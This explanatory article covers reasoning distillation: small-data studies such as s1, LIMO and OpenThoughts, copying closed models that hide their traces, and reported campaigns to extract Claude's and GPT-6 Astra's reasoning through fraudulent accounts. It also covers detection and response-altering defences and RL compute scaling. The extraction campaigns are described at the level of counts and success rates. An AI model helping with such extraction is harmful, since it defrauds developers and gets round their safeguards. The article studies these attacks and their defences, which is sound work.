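DeepSeek compared its distilled 32B model with a Qwen2.5-32B model it had trained only with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the other model, and led by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench. DAPO scored 50% on AIME, only slightly closer to the distilled model's result.

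Direct reinforcement learning was even harder with smaller models. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Size was not the only obstacle, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, reached 22.3% with reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. That was still well below the 55.5% scored by DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

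Distillation can also work with far less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. It argues that this can improve the base model more than direct reinforcement learning, and attributes the advantage to more flexible reasoning.

These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher. A team that can download R1 does not pay that cost, so distillation is clearly the better choice for a small model. But a developer trying to build the best model in the world has no better teacher to copy. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

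### A thousand examples or fewer

Two teams tested how few examples a student model needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

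The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% with a method the team calls budget forcing. When the model is about to end its trace, the program blocks the ending and adds "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Models trained on 1,000 random questions scored 36.7%, and models trained on 1,000 questions spread evenly across subjects, without regard to difficulty, scored 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for 1,000 questions. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full set offers no substantial gain. But each score comes from one attempt at 30 problems, a test small enough to easily miss a useful improvement, and their estimate of the full set's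 effect ranges from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used only 817 examples. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept those that even R1 and its 32B student often failed. For each problem they gathered solutions from people and from several models, including R1, and selected the clearest and most carefully checked. The same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model went from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024. (The two teams report different starting scores for one model, so their results are not strictly comparable.)

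The paper's headline comparison is with a student trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of worked solutions. That student scored 6.5%, lower than the model before this training, so the comparison mainly shows that training on the wrong kind of solution can make a model worse. A fairer comparison is with a student trained on 114,000 R1 traces, which scored 50.2%.

Ye and colleagues also varied the questions and the solutions separately. A model trained on 500 past AIME problems scored 51.5% on the 2024 exam, about 16 points more than one trained on 500 easy problems, although the past problems resemble the test more closely. When they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality, the student trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher than the one trained on the worst. The graders rewarded detailed explanation and frequent checking,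 and students trained on better solutions wrote longer answers, so length may explain some of the difference.

Both teams explain their results by saying that the examples bring out an ability the base model already had, much as the sharpening view explains reinforcement learning. The clearest support comes from a failed case, in which Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples and it scored 10.0% on AIME. That model has the same size and architecture as the newer Qwen model, but its pretraining included a smaller amount of good mathematics and code.

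Even with a good base model, more data seems to help. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800,000 samples, scored about 16 points higher on AIME than either small-data model. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can match that score with 1,000 examples.

### What mattered in OpenThoughts

The largest controlled study of reasoning data is by Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they generated 31,600 examples in a particular way, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They changed one step at a time and kept the best version before moving on:

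| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Source of questions | Average scores with different code sources ranged from 21.6% to 38.8% |
| Number of sources | The two best code sources gave 41.3%, the sixteen best 36.4% |
| Picking hard questions, or ones that get long answers | 4 to 6 points better than picking at random |
| Answers per question | 16 answers each to fewer questions worked about as well as one answer each to many |
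| Discarding bad answers | No clear gain |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B beat R1 by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics |

Questions written by language models worked as well as questions written by people. More surprisingly, discarding wrong answers didn't help. Muennighoff and colleagues had already trained on traces of which only 53.6% were correct, reasoning that the student needed to learn the process more than the answers. A long trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps, and discarding wrong answers tends to remove the hardest questions. The student's size may matter here too. In an earlier version of the dataset, the same team found that filtering out wrong answers lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%, so a team with a large student should probably keep the filter.

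QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, so QwQ's text may have been easier for the student to learn. That would fit the finding from on-policy distillation that students learn most from closely related teachers, but Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

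They then built a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ's traces. The resulting 7B model, OpenThinker3, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, nearly as high as DeepSeek's 14B student. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, which the team had set aside until its experiments were finished, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student. Guha and colleagues also report a 20.5-point lead over that student on GPQA Diamond, but this result is less trustworthy. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%, so most of that lead may come from how they ran the test.

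A few hundred examples may be enough to get a strong 32B model to write long, careful traces, but smaller models seem to need many more. A 7B student did better when trained on the OpenThoughts data than on either the LIMO examples or s1.1, a version of the s1 set with R1's traces in place of Gemini's. Training on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples gave 54.3% on AIME 2024, and increasing this to 1.2 million added almost 15 points.

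The base model mattered here too. Trained on the same 100,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B improved from about 5% to 37.0% but still finished 17 points behind Qwen.

### Newer teachers and smaller students

By late 2026 researchers could download much stronger teachers than R1. *CoTranslator* (2026), for example, takes its traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 and trains Qwen students with 4 to 8 billion parameters. But a better teacher doesn't necessarily help much. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on 88,900 examples, once with each of two teachers. The student averaged 80.6% on mathematics tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and 81.0% with V4-Flash, a difference that could be chance because each teacher was used in only one run. Several of the tests were also easy for the student, which already scored 85% to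 95% on them, so there was little room for improvement.

Small students have particular trouble with long traces. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which small students learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's results, since its 1.5B student improved greatly at mathematics after training on R1's long traces. The amount of data may explain the difference. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, whereas a small model trained on a few thousand long traces may learn to write at length before it learns to keep the reasoning on track.

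Some of those earlier studies compared which teacher produced the better student, but did not check whether the student had improved at all. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) included the student's score before distillation and found that training on a teacher's reasoning can leave the student worse than before. Current small models have already been trained on a lot of reasoning, and new traces can disrupt their existing skills, so it is worth testing them before distillation.

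One response is to make the traces easier to learn. Some researchers blend the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of a teacher, and students typically learn best from an intermediate blend. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) instead starts with a student's own attempts at questions that require facts from several documents, repairs them using the evidence, and trains the student on the repaired versions. For four students from two model families, this worked better than training on the answers alone or on the unrepaired attempts. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer but generates new reasoning for it in the style of the student's model family.

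### Copied habits and missing knowledge

Student models pick up their teacher's style so reliably that the style can identify the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek's six student models and a 32B model trained on s1.1, with ten candidate teachers for each. Its method correctly picked R1 all seven times. When the researchers gave the method only R1's final answers, without the reasoning traces, it never picked correctly, so the evidence was in the reasoning.

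Some of what looks like careful thought may be habit learned from training data. As an example of self-checking, Ye and colleagues quote a passage in which their student model writes "Wait, no" about converting 24 minutes to 0.4 hours, then confirms that the conversion is correct. But the student was trained on traces chosen for their frequent checks, and a model that learns to write "Wait" regularly will sometimes write it where nothing is wrong.

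The gains also depend heavily on the subject. OpenThinker3 improved greatly at mathematics, but it scored 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, compared with 12.7% for the model it started from. More data did not improve that score. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a similar split on everyday tasks. It compared two versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to process articles, one taught by a reasoning model (one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models) and the other by an ordinary Llama model. The version taught by the reasoning model wrote better summaries, but the two were about equally good at sorting articles into categories.

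One exception is LIMO, whose examples were all mathematics but whose student's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. A 32B model probably knows much more science than a 7B one, and longer reasoning can help it use that knowledge. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, and by far more on narrow ones such as the MATH problems. It describes the evidence as patchy and warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but less well in general.

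According to the same essay, imitation alone probably can't produce a model that reasons well across many settings, because this usually takes reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Agent tasks are a likely example, since a student's early mistake can put it in a situation that no saved trace covers. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for good training data to such tasks.

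On mathematics, code and science, reinforcement learning can further improve distilled models. DeepSeek did not apply it to its own distilled models but expected it to improve them substantially, and other teams have since confirmed this. AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 both started from DeepSeek's 7B distilled model and added reinforcement learning. Across the twelve tests in Guha and colleagues' final comparison, DeepSeek's model averaged 42.9%, AceReason 52.9% and Skywork 51.6%.

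OpenThinker3 averaged 55.3% without any reinforcement learning of its own, so better traces can improve a 7B model as much as reinforcement learning can. But OpenThinker3's teacher, QwQ-32B, had learned through reinforcement learning. It remains unclear whether students trained this way level off as they approach their teachers, though Guha and colleagues report one student that overtook its teacher in legal reasoning.

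## Copying closed models that hide their reasoning

The models distilled from R1 were trained on its full reasoning traces, which anyone can read. The strongest models to distill from are closed, and their developers hide the traces, partly to stop rivals from training on them. American developers say that several Chinese companies have trained on their models' outputs anyway, on a very large scale.

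### What closed developers withhold

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning traces since o1. Users see the final answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls the raw traces "protected reasoning" and warns that they can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

Google and Anthropic used to show more of their models' reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues could build s1 in early 2025 because Google's Gemini model displayed its traces at the time. In May 2025, Google replaced those traces with summaries, and Anthropic began summarizing Claude's longer traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) treats attempts to reconstruct Claude's traces as a form of attack.

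Closed developers also share few, if any, of a model's next-token probabilities. On-policy distillation depends on these, so outsiders cannot use a closed model the way DeepSeek uses its own specialist models. They can still collect the closed model's answers for their own model to imitate, ask the closed model to grade their model's answers, or have it write practice problems.

Tool actions are harder to hide than reasoning. When a coding agent works on a customer's computer, the customer's software has to receive each instruction to carry it out. Suppose the agent fixes a bug by opening two files, running a test, changing one line and running the test again. The customer can see all five actions and their results, though not why the agent chose that line. A rival could use the test to confirm that the fix worked and train a student model on the whole sequence, which offers much more to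 imitate than a bare final answer in mathematics.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. Student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after both groups had light reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses this as a safety argument for keeping the traces private, since they could pass on skills that are useful for hacking. The result also fits its commercial interest in doing so.

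### Learning without the traces

If a teacher model's reasoning is missing, a developer can have a model write a substitute. In *Trace Inversion*, for example, researchers trained a separate model to produce a detailed trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. But a model given the answer may justify it instead of working it out. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training student models on such justifications made them worse, even though every final answer had passed a check.

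They illustrate the problem with the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2. If the teacher first answers x = 3 and is then asked to explain that answer, it may show only that 3 works. Solving the equation from scratch also gives x = −1.

Their method first gets a short solution from the teacher, then asks it to derive each step separately from the original problem, correcting the short solution if it was wrong. The researchers join the expanded steps, discard solutions that contradict themselves, and fine-tune a student on the rest. They ran 16 comparisons, using two teachers, two students (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and four math and code tests. The method beat three published alternatives in 14 comparisons, and beat asking the teacher for one long explanation in all 16.

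Yu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of explanation helps with a single step. They gave a student the explanation, with the result removed, and counted how often it completed the step correctly. Their measure is

$$\text{SEIG}=\log_2\frac{P_{\text{step}}}{P_{\text{whole}}}$$

where $P_{\text{step}}$ is the student's success rate with the separately requested explanation and $P_{\text{whole}}$ is its rate with the matching part of one long explanation. If the rates were 60% and 30%, the value would be 1. Breaking the steps into still smaller pieces brought little further benefit.

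These results show that hiding a trace does not stop a student from learning how to reach an answer, but they are weaker evidence that a frontier model can be copied. Both teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, are open-weight models that the researchers treated as if their traces were hidden. The mathematics tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH-500, which Qwen2.5 may have seen in training. Expanding a five-line solution is also much easier than reconstructing a trace of 20,000 tokens, most of which may cover approaches the model abandoned.

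### Defences and their cost to users

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes combining safeguards on individual responses with detection of coordinated campaigns. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would produce about 8,600 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference matters because s1 and LIMO each needed only about a thousand examples. The 0.2% figure covers only the attacks that OpenAI's testers tried, and an unfamiliar one might work more often.

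One of the new safeguards discards the model's saved reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. This could also affect honest customers. If a programmer corrects a mistake in an old instruction, the model may have to work out its plan again. DeepSeek had the same problem with V3.2 when it deleted old traces.

O'Shei objects to hiding traces at all. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, and a trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, users may notice only when the agent does something destructive. OpenAI can still monitor the traces, but it doesn't know what every customer meant the agent to do.

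Another defence is to change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Anthropic was developing safeguards of this kind in February 2026 and said it wanted to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. In September, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, told developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation.

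The harm to ordinary users depends on how often a developer wrongly suspects them. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. A detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 999 accounts. More than nine in ten flagged accounts belong to ordinary customers, who would get subtly worse answers without knowing it. Customers would notice a refusal or a request for identification and could complain.

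Altered answers may not hurt a student model much either. Guha and colleagues found no clear gain from discarding wrong answers when they trained a 7B student, and Yu and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers were still useful if their intermediate reasoning was sound. A developer would probably have to corrupt the reasoning itself to do real damage. In mathematics and programming, a rival can also check solutions and discard bad ones. Tampering should work better on open-ended tasks, where errors are harder to detect, but ordinary users would also struggle to detect them.

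### Allegations up to February 2026

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. After R1 came out, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities.

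Anthropic's report the same month gave much more detail. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
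| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

DeepSeek had by far the smallest share, about 1% of the total. In some prompts it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and in others it used Claude as a reward model. Grades from Claude could guide reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check, so they might be more useful to DeepSeek than the same number of answers to imitate.

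Anthropic says it made the attributions with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The link to model development is clearest for MiniMax, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. The timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders mostly cannot check its attributions.

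### Moonshot and GPT-6 Astra

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a journalist that the model was "pretty good" but that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, 22 July 2026).

On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity started at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity but that it was unclear whether all the activity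 was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding more information for security reasons.

Most of this activity came after K3 was public, so it can hardly explain how good K3 was, though it could have helped with a later model.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI makes the broadest claim. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. They also say the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

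Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with known dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train a particular model, but they don't refute the general accusation.

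The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about a month before K3 came out, which probably left enough time to use the data for some late fine-tuning but not for pretraining. *Kimi K3* instead attributes many of the training examples to specialized versions of Moonshot's own earlier models. Both accounts could be true if the examples came from several sources.

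A month later The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies these as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the following week. The story cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that no public technical evidence confirms the claim.

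The report is plausible. OpenAI released Astra in early September, which left about six weeks for post-training, and Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training. OpenAI's own 54.0% figure suggests that Astra's traces were not well protected at first. But none of this shows that DeepSeek or Moonshot trained on them.

### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek replied most clearly during the peer review of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had seen AI-written text on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from Hugging Face, could not be completely sure,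 but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's training method probably didn't need OpenAI's examples.

The denial covers only reasoning examples from one company, so DeepSeek could have used ordinary answers, grades or another developer's model without contradicting it. It came in 2025, before the allegations about Claude and Astra. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the Astra story a day after it appeared, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026).

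Some people reject the idea that distillation is a kind of theft. Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia called it "competition". Nvidia has an interest in the dispute because it would gain from selling more chips to Chinese developers. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. These interests don't make either company wrong, but they are a reason to judge Anthropic's counts of exchanges separately from its interpretation of them.

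Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because those developers trained their own models on huge amounts of text scraped from the internet. Just Security treats this as an objection that any serious case for sanctions has to answer.

American developers also build on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several American products based on Chinese open-weight models. Research laboratories do the same. For example, NVIDIA's ProRL experiment started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. R1's licence permits this, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and says that the campaigns broke its terms of service. Still, the American projects are evidence that Chinese developers contribute to others' work as well as taking from it.

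### How much the copying helped

The evidence that people sent large numbers of queries is fairly good. Several American companies independently report them, and Anthropic gives counts and explains how it attributed them. It is reasonable to infer that the Chinese laboratories trained on at least some of the answers, especially in MiniMax's case. The evidence for how much this improved their models is much weaker. Anthropic says the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. Even Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

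The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a developer gained from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, many of which weren't reasoning problems, are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its distilled models. But a small dataset can have a large effect. In s1, training on 1,000 well-chosen traces nearly doubled a 32B model's AIME score. The effect depends on what the model can already do. A developer with a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning may gain little from more mathematics solutions, but a lot from examples of a new kind of agent task.

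There is good evidence that R1 didn't need distillation from a closed model for its mathematics, since R1-Zero and the DAPO model both learned from checked answers alone. This evidence doesn't extend to the agent skills of the 2026 models. Those skills are harder to train with a simple checker, and they are mainly what Moonshot and MiniMax were seeking.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the closed model's outputs and once without. Only the accused companies could do this, since nobody else has the rest of their training data. Another option is to look for signs of the teacher in the student's writing, as in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. OpenAI could try this on K3.1 Pro, because it has Astra's reasoning traces and Moonshot publishes its model's weights. But the method failed when it had only the teacher's final answers, so it might miss a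 student that had learned from answers or tool actions. Hiding the traces makes the model harder to copy, and it also makes the allegation harder for anyone outside OpenAI to check.

### Legal and policy responses

The September advisory offers guidance to American companies and imposes no penalties on the Chinese ones. Besides altered responses, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend better detection and more information sharing between developers. Johnson reports that OpenAI has shared details of the July campaign with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because it believes their models had the same weakness.

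It is unclear which laws a distiller breaks. A developer can close accounts that violate its terms of service, but Just Security says that whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets is a novel question. A charge of unauthorized access might fit better where people used fraudulent accounts, but American prosecutors would struggle to enforce it against anyone in China. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked Congress to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates terms of service.

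Just Security instead proposes three stages of pressure under existing powers. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. It would then use emergency powers to cut off their access to American cloud computing for AI training and to sanction individuals involved in the campaigns. If the companies still didn't stop, it would block their property and dealings altogether. The article acknowledges that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals.

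By mid-September, China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The Entity List may also be less effective than its supporters hope. The United States added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025 over its alleged role in modernizing China's military, and the company has since trained and released GLM-5.

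## Compute, training environments and cost

A developer that doesn't train on a closed model's answers has to pay for more reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, which is accurate for what it covers but excludes most of R1's development cost. The 2026 models also needed large numbers of simulated workplaces for training in tool use, which R1 mostly did without.

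### What the $294,000 covers

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips (64 × 8) for about 198 hours. Reposts sometimes misstate the number of chips, but 512 fits the reported total, since 512 × 198 is 101,376 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip).

| Stage | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
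|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental rate, and the total doesn't include the base model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. That implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or $5.3 million at the same rate, which is close to the $6 million usually quoted for the base model. Outsiders can avoid this expense by downloading DeepSeek-V3-Base, but a team that wants a better base model has to pay for one.

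The total also omits experiments, including DeepSeek's first trials of its method, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips. These experiments may have cost a lot, since Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. DeepSeek's published settings save anyone copying the method some of this work, but not all of it. Yu and colleagues' first attempt, which used plain GRPO, fell far short of DeepSeek's result.

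Spending on reinforcement learning has also grown since R1. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Ten runs the size of R1-Zero's training run would cost about $2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rate, which is still less than the cost of training the base model.

### How results grow with compute

Before paying for a long run, a developer would like to know how much it will improve the model. Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, nearly three times R1's total and on newer chips. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. Accuracy followed this curve:

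$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the accuracy after using compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy with a ceiling of 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1. The model reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 50% after 4,000. Doubling the compute from 16,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours raises accuracy only from 56.7% to 58.2%.

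The curve can predict the results of training that a developer hasn't run yet. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the next 50,000, and the model's accuracy followed the forecast closely. Such forecasts are useful because the method that looks best early on can level off at a lower accuracy than others.

Some choices raised the accuracy ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer alone raised it from 52% to 61%, by reducing the mismatch in probabilities between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model. Replacing DAPO's clipping rule with GSPO or CISPO also gave a large improvement. Bigger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher final accuracy. A larger mixture-of-experts Llama 4 model overtook the 8B model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

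Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, letting the model write new answers while training continued left fewer chips idle. Khatri and colleagues also found similar performance whether they divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, or skipped that step, as Dr. GRPO does, so the argument over that term may matter little in practice.

The distinction between the two kinds of choice is not firm. Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted them one at a time. Most of these versions had about the same ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model, though they kept it because it still helped the larger Llama model. A setting that greatly improves a weak recipe can apparently add almost nothing to a strong one.

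ScaleRL spares teams that copy it much of this searching, but testing a new idea the same way still takes a lot of compute. The curve becomes reliable only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, and many of the test runs used 16,000. The curve also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so it can't be used to predict how much a better base model would help.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how to divide a compute budget among answers per problem, problems per update and number of updates. Its experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As the budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of runs, 2,048 answers per problem did no better than 512. Khatri and colleagues had found that this number hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

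Drawing more answers per problem helps with hard problems because fewer groups end up with no correct answer. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, only 3% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, compared with 64% of groups of 512. A richer developer can therefore get a training signal from problems that give a poorer one almost none. Cheng and colleagues found that on problems the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, extra answers mostly made it more consistent.

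It is less clear whether such curves hold outside mathematics and code. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks, not language models, to play two video games. Their formulas made good predictions for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. But in one game, the best network size shrank for a while as compute increased, and they argue that reinforcement learning won't follow a predictable law in every environment.

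### From problems to environments

Training a model on a mathematics problem requires only a question and a stored answer. To train a model to fix software or process a company's invoices, a developer has to build a training environment, where the model can act and a program can score the result. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) was an early open account of building these environments on a large scale, using both real and synthetic ones.

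*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek now builds coding environments almost automatically. One AI agent checks that a public software project can run in isolation, picks a point in its history and designs a task. Some of the tests fail at first and should pass once the task is done, while others should pass throughout, to catch solutions that break something else. A second agent installs the software and removes traces of the answer. Several other agents then attempt the task, an inspector reviews their work for flaws in the environment, and a repair agent fixes them.

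For office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business software. It bases them on sessions that employees and partners volunteered, and uses the model's failures to create new tasks. This approach may be harder to copy than the coding environments, because anyone can start from public code but a new developer has few users whose sessions it could learn from.

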